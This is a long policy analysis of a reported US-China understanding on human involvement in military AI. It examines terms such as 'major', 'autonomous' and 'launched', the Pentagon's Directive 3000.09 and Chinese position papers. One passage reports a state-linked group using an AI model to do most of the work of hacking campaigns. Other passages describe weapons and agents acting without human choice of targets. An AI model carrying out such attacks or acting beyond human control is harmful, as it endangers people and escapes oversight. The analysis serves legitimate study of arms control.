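Rule A could mean that a person must take part in each decision as the software makes it, or only that a person must have set the system up. The first reading would ban automatic ship defences that both navies have relied on for decades. The second would ban almost nothing, since a person always sets the system up. Bessent gave Rules A and B in the same sentence, which favours the second, weaker reading, because if a person had to take part in every decision, Rule B's separate ban on autonomy in major actions would add nothing. Lawyers often read statutes this way, assuming that each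 clause has a purpose, but the argument is weaker for a live interview.

Rules B and C overlap. If software began a blockade with no person involved, it would break both. If a president ordered the blockade and software then ran it for a week, choosing which ships to fire on, that would satisfy Rule C because a person launched the operation, but it would break Rule B because the software would be acting autonomously in a major action. Rule C adds to Rule B only because it doesn't mention SI, so it would also cover a major attack set off by a timer or a simple tripwire.

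Rule B is therefore the most demanding of the three, and how much it demands depends on the words "major" and "autonomous".

### What counts as "major"

Invading Taiwan would be a major action, and shooting down one small drone over open sea would usually be a minor one. For most cases in between, whether an action counts as major depends on what one measures.

A rule based on the number of deaths would be hard to apply because nobody knows that number beforehand. The officers who approved the strike at Minab thought they were attacking a military site. A rule could use expected deaths instead, but the estimate would rest on the same intelligence, which may be wrong. Either rule would also leave out actions that kill nobody but bring countries close to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump prepared to bomb Iran in response and, by his own account, called off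 the strikes ten minutes before they were due.

That episode suggests judging actions by their risk of escalation, the test closest to the rule's purpose. But that risk depends on how the other government will react, so the officer applying the rule would have to guess.

The kind of target is easier to judge in advance. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar in southern Russia that detects incoming nuclear missiles. The attack worried American officials because Russia might have feared that someone was disabling its warning system before a nuclear strike. A list of sensitive targets could include such a radar, even if few people work there.

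An army could also call an action major if only a president or a senior commander may order it. Officers already know who may order what, so this test would be simple to apply. But a government could make the rule cover fewer actions by letting lower-ranking officers order them.

Governments take advantage of vague words about the scale of a war. A US law of 1973 normally gives a president 60 days to keep forces in "hostilities" without the approval of Congress. In 2011, after American operations in Libya had passed that limit, the Obama administration argued that they did not amount to hostilities. It said that the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. A government could use the same four points to argue that a month of strikes run by AI was not "major", though a list of targets would make that argument hardest to sustain.

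### Whether a simple chip is "SI"

The meaning of "SI" is clearer than that of "major", at least in the US. Trump's September order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), uses the term for everything that US law already calls AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The legal definition, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system perceives its surroundings, uses automated analysis to turn its perceptions into a model, and works out options from that model.

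A small target-recognition chip in the nose of a drone counts as "SI" under the American definition because it receives pictures from a camera, matches a shape to its model of a tank and works out how to steer towards it. It counts even though it can do nothing else.

An automatic ship's gun probably counts as well, even if it follows rules that engineers wrote decades ago, because its computer uses radar readings to model a missile's path and decide when to shoot. The statute treats machine learning, in which a system improves "without being explicitly programmed", as only one application of AI, so older software is not automatically exempt. A sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it would fall outside the definition because it doesn't model anything.

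China has not accepted this definition, and the US government may change it. Trump ordered a new definition, but no draft seems to have been made public since the deadline passed in late November. A narrower definition would let American officials say, without negotiating with China, that the Shenzhen understanding covers fewer weapons. The name also already had a technical meaning when Trump adopted it, as Croxton explained in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so a government could use that older meaning to argue that the promise does not cover a tank-spotting chip.

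### When a machine is "autonomous" and when an operation is "launched"

Ten drones searching a stretch of sea for landing ships could be called autonomous because software decided to send them, or because they choose which ships to attack, even if an officer sent them. A stricter definition would require both that the drones choose which ships to attack and that nobody can call them back.

If "autonomous" describes only the decision to send the drones, Rule B adds almost nothing to Rule C. If it means that nobody can call them back, a radio link with a recall button would satisfy Rule B, even if the officer holding the button could not see what the drones had found. Under the usual meaning, that the weapon chooses its own targets, Rule B has a real effect because it applies to the decision about whom to attack.

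"Launched" is also ambiguous, because in English a commander can launch an operation or a missile. A Chinese text would probably have to choose between *fadong*, to start a war or an offensive, and *fashe*, to fire a missile or a rocket. Bessent spoke of an operation, so *fadong* is the more natural translation. With that word, Rule C would have required a person to take part in the decision to start the campaign against Iran, but not in decisions about the thousands of strikes that followed, unless each strike counted as a separate operation. Many of those strikes were on targets that nobody had identified when the campaign began.

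### Seven hard cases

The table takes "involved" in its weak sense, which includes setting a system up beforehand, and "autonomous" in its usual one.

| Case | Rule A (any decision) | Rule B (autonomy in major actions) | Rule C (launch of major operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at incoming missiles | Kept, because the crew switched it on | Kept, if defending one ship is not major | Kept |
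| Drone that picks its target after jamming cuts its link | Kept, because a crew sent it | Kept against a lorry, broken against a warship | Kept |
| AI-made target list approved in bulk | Kept | Kept, because a person formally decides | Kept |
| Drone swarm in the Taiwan Strait | Kept if a person sent it | Broken if the drones choose which ships to attack | Kept if a person sent it |
| Cyberattack carried out by AI agents | Kept if a person set the task | Depends on the damage | Kept if a person set the task |
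| Automatic retaliation authorised in advance | Kept, because a person authorised it | Broken if the retaliation is major | Unclear |
| Nuclear launch by software, with no human order | Kept only if installing the software counts | Broken | Broken |

The ship's gun makes a strict reading of Rule A hard to accept. The American version, Phalanx, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that entered service in 1980 and can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Without an operator, it can search for a missile, assess whether it is a threat, track it, shoot and check whether it has hit. Chinese warships carry similar guns. In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in little more than six seconds. Keeping a person in charge of each shot can also lead to deaths.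 In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

Neither government is likely to have promised to give up these guns, which pose little danger to people when they fire at missiles over open water. Rule B allows them if "major" excludes the defence of a single ship. But a government that defined "major" by escalation might decide the rule did apply after a gun hit an airliner.

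The jammed drone is a harder case because the enemy decides when it becomes autonomous. A pilot steers it by radio until a jammer cuts the link, and then its own software takes over. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used small drones whose software keeps them on course for a target after the link fails. If the pilot had already marked a tank and the drone only follows it, a person chose the target and no rule would be broken. If the link fails earlier and the drone looks for a tank by itself, it is acting autonomously. Engineers decide beforehand whether it will then search, fly home or crash, so the owner is still responsible for what it does. Under Rule B, a drone that lost its link could still hunt for lorries but, if sinking a warship counts as major, would have to abandon an attack on one.

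An officer who approves an AI-made target list with one click, without reading it, satisfies all three rules. Defining "major" or "SI" more carefully would not change this, because "involved" requires so little.

A drone swarm in the Taiwan Strait is the case with the most at stake for both countries. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to gain time for other forces to arrive. Drones in a swarm share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves. If 1,000 drones each found a target within the same ten minutes and 20 officers had to approve every attack, each officer would have to make 50 decisions, with 12 seconds for each. Jamming would also prevent many of the drones from sending requests for approval.

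Commanders would therefore be tempted to let the swarm choose. This would not break Rule A or Rule C, since a person would have sent the drones. Rule B would forbid it, because sinking an invasion fleet is a major action by any test. A government could argue, though poorly, that each attack on a landing craft is a small action, and nothing Bessent said rules that out.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already done most of the work in real hacking campaigns. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. That would easily satisfy Rule A. It is less clear whether such a campaign is "military", because a civilian intelligence service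 may run it and stealing files is usually espionage. If agents shut down a port's power supply during a war, most people would call it a military action, and perhaps a major one.

Bessent mentioned cyberattacks using Chinese AI models in the same interview, according to AsiaOne, but he did not connect them with the promise about human involvement. This mildly suggests that he was thinking of missiles and aircraft. Unlike a missile, an AI agent can spread to networks that nobody named in its instructions. If it damaged a hospital that way, a person would have launched the operation without choosing the hospital as a target.

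Automatic retaliation separates the human decision from the attack by hours or even years. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system for nuclear war. Perimeter, which became operational in 1985, was meant for use if an attack killed the leadership. Once commanders activated it in a crisis, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, the power to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners had considered a design without those officers but decided against it.

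A system without the officers would satisfy Rule A, because a leader had switched it on, but it would break Rule B. Whether it would satisfy Rule C is unclear, because a person launched the operation if it began when the leader activated the system, but not if it began when the missiles left the ground. The same doubt applies to conventional weapons, for example if a commander orders coastal batteries to fire automatically on any fleet that attacks first.

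All three rules would stop software from ordering a nuclear launch by itself, which the Lima pledge had already ruled out. The month before Lima, a Biden memorandum on national security had also barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, GZERO Media reported. But the three rules, like the pledge, would still let a president order a launch in response to a false AI report of an attack. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, urged Trump before his May visit to Beijing to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Experts at that level could discuss warning software, which a rule about launching would not cover.

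Across the seven cases, Rule A in its weak sense forbids at most a nuclear launch without an order. Rule C forbids that and possibly automatic retaliation. Only Rule B would change how either country might fight over Taiwan.

### Whether to leave the words vague

Diplomats often leave a word undefined on purpose, and the United States and China have done so before. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said it "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China. Beijing could read this as close to acceptance, and Washington as a description of what others believe. The two governments have disagreed about Taiwan ever since, but the ambiguity let them begin a relationship that precise wording would have prevented.

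Leaving terms vague could help with military AI too. If Trump and Xi had tried to decide in an hour whether a ship's gun was autonomous, they would probably have agreed on nothing. Generals who would oppose a ban on a particular drone can accept the word "major". Exact definitions can also reveal secrets. If a treaty required every drone to turn back ten seconds after losing its link, an enemy would know that jamming the signal for eleven seconds was enough to turn one back. Vague words also last longer, because nobody in 2026 can list the weapons that will exist in 2036.

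The main objection is that each government can decide for itself that it has complied. This happened with the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, which the two countries signed in 1972. It barred them from turning silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans published their own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviets then put a much larger missile, the SS-19, into silos built for a light one. American critics were furious, but the agreement gave them little ground for calling the move a violation. The next treaty, in 1979, defined a heavy missile by its weight and the weight it could carry.

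The missile case is a better guide to the Shenzhen understanding than the sentence about Taiwan, which worked because neither government had to change what it was doing. Engineers need a weapons rule specific enough to determine what a drone should do when its link fails, and "no autonomy in major actions" is too vague for that. Vagueness could even make a crisis worse. If a Chinese drone swarm sank an American ship, Washington might believe that China had broken its word when Beijing sincerely thought the rule did not apply.

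Secrecy is a reason to withhold some definitions from the public, but it doesn't justify leaving terms undefined, because officials could agree on the definitions in private and publish only the principle. They could also define what a weapon may attack without revealing how it finds its targets or how long it waits for a signal.

### The fewest definitions that would help

The two governments could begin by dropping the term "SI". Rule C already does without it. If the promise covered any machine, nobody would have to decide whether a chip or an old gun was intelligent enough. Three definitions would then settle most of the hard cases:

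- An action is major if it uses a nuclear weapon or attacks a crewed ship or aircraft, a military base, a city, a civilian network such as a power grid, or any part of the other side's nuclear forces and their warning systems.
- A machine acts autonomously unless a person has chosen the particular target, after the event that prompted the attack.
- A person has to launch an operation again whenever it moves to a new area or a new kind of target, or runs beyond a time limit set in advance.

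The ship's gun could keep firing at missiles, because a missile is not on the list of major targets. A jammed drone could look for lorries within its area and time limit, but it could attack a warship only if a person had already picked that ship. Agents could not move from a military network to a hospital's without a new decision. Automatic retaliation against any listed target would be forbidden, because the person would have made the decision before the attack that prompted the retaliation. A nuclear launch without a human order would also be forbidden.

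Approving a target list in bulk would still satisfy the wording, because the officer would formally have chosen every target on it. Only a stricter word than "involved" could rule this out.

The two governments would be most likely to refuse limits on the swarm. Under these definitions, a person would have to choose each crewed ship that the drones attacked, and an American commander facing an invasion fleet and heavy jamming might lose most of the swarm's value. Chinese commanders planning to keep American carriers away would object for the same reason. The governments could exempt attacks in a declared war zone, which would make the rule easier to accept, but it would then not apply in the war they are both preparing for. They could also let a person choose a named group of ships instead of each one. A commander could then send the swarm against a fleet that reconnaissance had already identified,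 but not against whatever ships it found in the strait.

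## Whether US and Chinese military rules already say this

The Shenzhen understanding changes nothing if American and Chinese commanders already have to do everything Bessent described. Neither country's published policy requires a person to choose every target. The Pentagon's detailed public directive on autonomous weapons allows such weapons once senior officials have reviewed them. China has published principles that it wants all countries to follow, but no comparable rules for its own armed forces.

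### What the American directive requires

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012. A directive is an internal order, so the armed forces must follow it, but the Pentagon's leaders can change it without asking Congress.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates these categories to more familiar terms. Roughly, a semi-autonomous weapon has a person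 "in the loop", and an autonomous weapon supervised by an operator has a person "on the loop".

An operator can also select a particular group of targets, such as one flotilla of enemy ships, but not a type of ship. If a commander sends a drone swarm against a flotilla that reconnaissance has found, the swarm is semi-autonomous, even if the drones divide the ships among themselves. The same swarm is autonomous if its orders are to sink any landing craft it finds in the Taiwan Strait. A compromise that let commanders choose a particular group of ships would thus use a distinction that American officers already know.

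The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving this phrase as ambiguous in the new version as it was in 2012. American officials defend the flexibility, saying the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the target and the place. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the standard requires "broader human involvement" in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

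Suppose an officer studies a stretch of sea, confirms that no civilian ships are there and releases armed drones into it for an hour. The officer may have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the directive, even though no person will choose which ships the drones attack. Bessent's word, "involvement", fairly describes what American policy requires of this officer.

Other requirements are more exact. The armed forces must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching it off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek an operator's input before continuing. A jammed drone can't contact its operator, so it would have to break off if it reached the edge of its area. Inside that area, it could continue its attack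 if its approved design allowed this.

### Who approves a weapon and what escapes review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before the armed forces put them into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

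If the US Navy wanted a drone boat that finds and rams enemy patrol craft by itself, reviewers would first check whether the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to ships that are not targets, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Once the boat was built, they would check the test results, the training of its operators and a completed legal review. If the Navy later made substantial changes to the boat's software or intended targets, it would have to repeat the process.

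Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
- supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

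The automatic guns on American warships fall into the second group. A human operator must be able to stop such a gun, but the directive does not address whether the operator would have time to do so when a missile is six seconds away.

The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, mines and software that is not part of a weapon system. The last exclusion seems to cover a program like Maven when it only proposes targets. The AI agents that might shut down a port and the software behind the target lists in Iran would therefore not need this review, though ordinary legal and military rules would still apply.

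In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the requirement for appropriate human judgment. Congress has since passed a law, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that requires the Pentagon to tell it about such waivers. Commanders would be most likely to ask for a waiver in a war over Taiwan, where a ban on autonomy in major actions would also matter most.

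None of this requires a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text does not use it either. Yet a defence official told reporters in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is wrong as a description of the rules, though the official may have been describing how American forces have used their weapons so far.

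### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon may have finished the update without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, so some members could know more than the public.

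The memorandum gives some idea of what the new version might look like. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI, and it cancels Biden's 2024 AI memorandum and its accompanying guidance. But it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That describes a person on the loop, so a weapon that chose its own targets could meet the definition as long as its radio link to that person worked.

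Trump also complained in the memorandum that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He presumably had China in mind. If he was right about Chinese practice, a promise to keep humans involved would require China to change more than the United States.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth that DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead American weapons to hit American or allied troops. He added that an enemy might trick a weapon put into service too quickly into causing such an incident, so that an angry ally would close its bases to US forces. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff working on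 civilian harm.

Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software that finds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to AI used in planning missions and selecting targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". The bill would also bring American policy closer to Bessent's phrase "any military decisions", which could include decisions about whom to put on a target list.

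### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 called for an "AI-first" military and started projects on drone swarms and on AI agents that would help plan campaigns and carry out strikes. It treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not quite do what its makers intend. Hegseth also told the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association noted that this implied the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

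Anthropic refused. It was willing to adapt its terms for the Pentagon, but not to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might "prove critical for our national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But he said current AI was not reliable enough to power them.

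The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either thing. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted a limit in the contract, which would hold even if the Pentagon changed its mind. The Pentagon wanted to be bound only by the law and by its own policies, and it can rewrite those policies.

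The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Good Morning America (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had then signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

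Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy for every supplier, whatever the courts finally decide about Anthropic. No company may keep the ability to block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The dispute concerned a possible future use more than a current one. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. But the dispute does affect what a promise to China would be worth, because the Shenzhen understanding is not law and so does not narrow "any lawful use". A supplier could not refuse to help with a fully autonomous attack because Trump had promised Xi not to make one. OpenAI's agreement with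 the Pentagon, as the company published it, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive uses the word "judgment" and not "control", it is unclear how much that clause forbids. Hegseth could give the understanding practical force by writing it into the directive.

### Who watches over the American rules

Congress has mostly asked for information. The 2025 defence act requires yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The Institute for Law & AI found nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. One created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on the most advanced systems, and another required a standard way of assessing AI models. Many of the others were meant to speed up the adoption of AI.

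DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's senior review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers ever reject a weapon.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found weaknesses in related safeguards in October 2026. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also told the auditors that AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons that recognise targets. The guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so these findings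 do not prove that anyone has broken the directive. The staffing shortage does suggest that the Pentagon would have few people to carry out a new promise.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers divide the modernisation of their armed forces into three overlapping stages. "Mechanization" introduced tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatization" connected them through sensors and networks. "Intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*) adds AI that can interpret data from those networks, recommend a plan and control machines. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon. At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

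The idea applies to whole campaigns more than to individual weapons. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's network of radars, command posts and supply lines, then strike several of them at once. An army that could do this in minutes would paralyse an enemy whose staff needed hours.

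Speed tempts Chinese commanders, like American ones, to let AI act without waiting for human approval. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the researcher Elsa Kania, describes Chinese officers who expected AI-driven combat to move faster than human minds could follow. If they are right, waiting for a person to approve each step would lose the advantage that intelligentized warfare is supposed to bring.

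The PLA also has its own reason to rely on machines. Its leaders have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their orders or respond to surprises, which are among the faults they call the "five incapables". Software that proposes a plan could make up for a commander's inexperience, but an inexperienced commander would also be the least able to notice a bad plan.

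The PLA, however, belongs to the Communist Party, which puts political officers alongside commanders to keep the army loyal. A party so concerned about who gives orders is unlikely to want machines starting major operations on their own. The army's newspaper has accordingly carried articles arguing that AI should assist commanders, not replace them. These arguments closely match Bessent's rule about launching operations. They have less to do with whether a drone may choose a target after a commander has sent it, because the Party would still control the officer who sent it.

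### What China's official papers promise

China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls on all countries, especially the major powers, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek absolute military superiority through it. The paper says they should keep weapons under human control and make sure people can suspend them at any time. It also says people should be involved throughout a weapon's life and bear final responsibility.

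Taken literally, this is stricter than the American directive. If an enemy jams a drone's link, nobody can suspend the drone, so an army that followed the paper could not let it keep searching for targets. But the paper is a diplomatic document that says what countries "need" to do. It names no Chinese office that must approve a weapon and gives no orders to Chinese officers.

A Chinese working paper from July 2022 goes into more detail. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and an unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

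- it is lethal;
- it acts without human intervention or control during its entire task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills or injures regardless of conditions, surroundings and targets;
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, and hardly any real weapon would. A drone that circles over the Taiwan Strait, identifies a landing craft and attacks it is lethal, and jamming could make it impossible to stop. But if its software looks only for landing craft and doesn't change during the flight, the drone is neither indiscriminate nor evolving, so it stays off the list. An officer could also keep it off the list by retaining the ability to recall it.

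A weapon with all five characteristics would be useless to any sensible commander, since it might attack its own side. It would already be illegal too, because the law of war forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. China could therefore accept a ban on everything it calls unacceptable without giving up any weapon its armed forces are likely to want.

Under the same paper, acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The jammed drone fits neither category, because nobody can suspend it and it lacks some of the features of an unacceptable weapon. A Chinese diplomat could therefore use the paper to object to the drone if it were American or to defend it if it were Chinese.

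China's November 2025 arms-control white paper calls for prudence in the military use of AI and for human control of weapons, but it gives no test for what counts as control. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always stay under human control. Chinese diplomats had used that phrase about weapons for years, and Xi applied it to AI in general.

### What China is building

China has shown many uncrewed vehicles. In 2020 a state-owned electronics company tested a truck with 48 launch tubes for small attack drones that fly as a swarm. China's military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included jet drones designed to fly with crewed fighters and very large underwater drones. Such displays show that the vehicles exist, but not how they choose their targets, because a drone looks the same whether a pilot or its own software steers it.

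Purchasing records are better evidence of priorities. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020. The largest group was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles. The study covers only public contracts, which probably exclude the most sensitive work, and its data are now six years old.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Combat support may mean carrying ammunition, so this is not evidence that the vehicle decides whom to attack. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of lethal strikes with full autonomy. Advertisements exaggerate, and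 Esper had an interest in making China look reckless. Still, a company would be unlikely to have advertised this feature abroad if its government treated it as forbidden.

### The two sets of rules compared

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What is an autonomous weapon? | One that selects and attacks targets without further human input, even under supervision | "Unacceptable" if it has five features together; "acceptable" if always under human control |
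| What must a person do? | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment | Keep control and be able to suspend the weapon, as a principle for all states |
| What are the exceptions? | No senior review for supervised defences and some other systems; cyber weapons and mines not covered | None published |
| Who approves a weapon? | Three senior officials, twice, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Not public |
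| What is published? | The directive and related laws, but little about particular weapons | Position papers and white papers, but no equivalent directive |

China's stated principle is stricter than the American standard, but the US has far more developed procedures. An American officer can look up which approvals a weapon needs. If Chinese officers have a similar rulebook, it is secret, and it could be stricter or looser than the position Chinese diplomats state abroad.

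### Whether the understanding restates existing policy

There is good evidence that the Shenzhen understanding adds nothing to US rules. Parnell used the words "human involvement" nine months before Bessent said humans must be "involved". Somebody activates every weapon under Directive 3000.09, which already satisfies the weaker reading of Bessent's rule about "any military decisions". Major operations begin with an order from a president or senior commander, which satisfies the rule about launching them. China can also claim that the understanding adds nothing, because its papers have promised human control since at least 2021.

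Neither government has announced an order to its armed forces because of Shenzhen, and this supports the same conclusion. But two weeks is a short time to change military policy, and orders about how forces may fight are often secret.

### Whether it tightens the rules

Bessent said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." If "autonomous" has its usual meaning, both countries would have to forbid some uses that their published policies now allow. Once a weapon that chooses its own targets has passed review under Directive 3000.09, US commanders may use it within the limits of that approval, however large the battle. China's working paper accepts highly autonomous weapons as long as people can stop them.

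The understanding also covers more kinds of software than the US directive. American reviewers do not examine cyber weapons under the directive or, apparently, programs that only propose targets, though both can make or shape military decisions.

To carry out this rule, the Pentagon would need to change its rules of engagement, the orders on when and how commanders may use force, as well as its approval process. The directive mainly covers which weapons the armed forces may develop and put into service, whereas Bessent was talking about what they may do in a major action. The same drone could be acceptable against a lone supply boat but forbidden against an invasion fleet, and commanders would need that distinction in their orders. China would need something similar, whatever its internal rules are now.

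The argument that the understanding really tightens existing military rules rests almost entirely on Bessent's wording in one interview. If he used "autonomous" loosely, to mean that no machine should start a war by itself, there is little reason to think the rules have been tightened.

### Whether it conflicts with weapons being built

Ten days after Bessent's interview, the Pentagon set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command, which Hegseth announced plans for on 30 September, is to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already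 has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

It is unclear why a government that had just given up autonomy in major military actions would create a command named after it. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior American military and defence leaders have also said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. These leaders can cite Chinese swarms and underwater drones as a reason, and Chinese planners can make the same argument about American drones.

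The command's name does not prove that its drones will choose their own targets. The memo describes the command's mission as building affordable "unmanned" forces in large numbers, and an unmanned aircraft can have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target. Bessent's wording also restricts what armed forces do, not what they build or buy. The United States and China could both stockpile drones capable of choosing their own targets and still keep the promise, as long as a person chose the targets.

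That would be difficult to sustain in a war over Taiwan. If communications were jammed, each commander could have thousands of drones able to find ships by themselves but be under orders not to let them do so. Commanders will probably ask for the restriction to be lifted unless the two governments train their forces to fight under it.

The evidence so far best supports the claim that the understanding restates American policy, because Trump's government had used nearly the same language before and has not publicly changed any rule since. There is too little evidence about China to make a similar judgment. The overdue update of Directive 3000.09 will be the best early test of whether the understanding changes American policy. If Hegseth's officials took Bessent's wording seriously, the new text would distinguish major military actions from minor ones, which the 2023 version does not do.

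## How it fits the international debate on autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi talked in Shenzhen on 19 November, diplomats in Geneva were on the fourth day of a five-day conference reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They were deciding whether to negotiate a new agreement on autonomous weapons, machines that choose whom to attack. Bessent gave his CNBC interview on Friday, the conference's last scheduled day. The conference ran through that night and ended before dawn on Saturday with no commitment to binding rules, which the United States and Russia both opposed.

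### A new treaty or existing law

Nearly every government accepts that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions.

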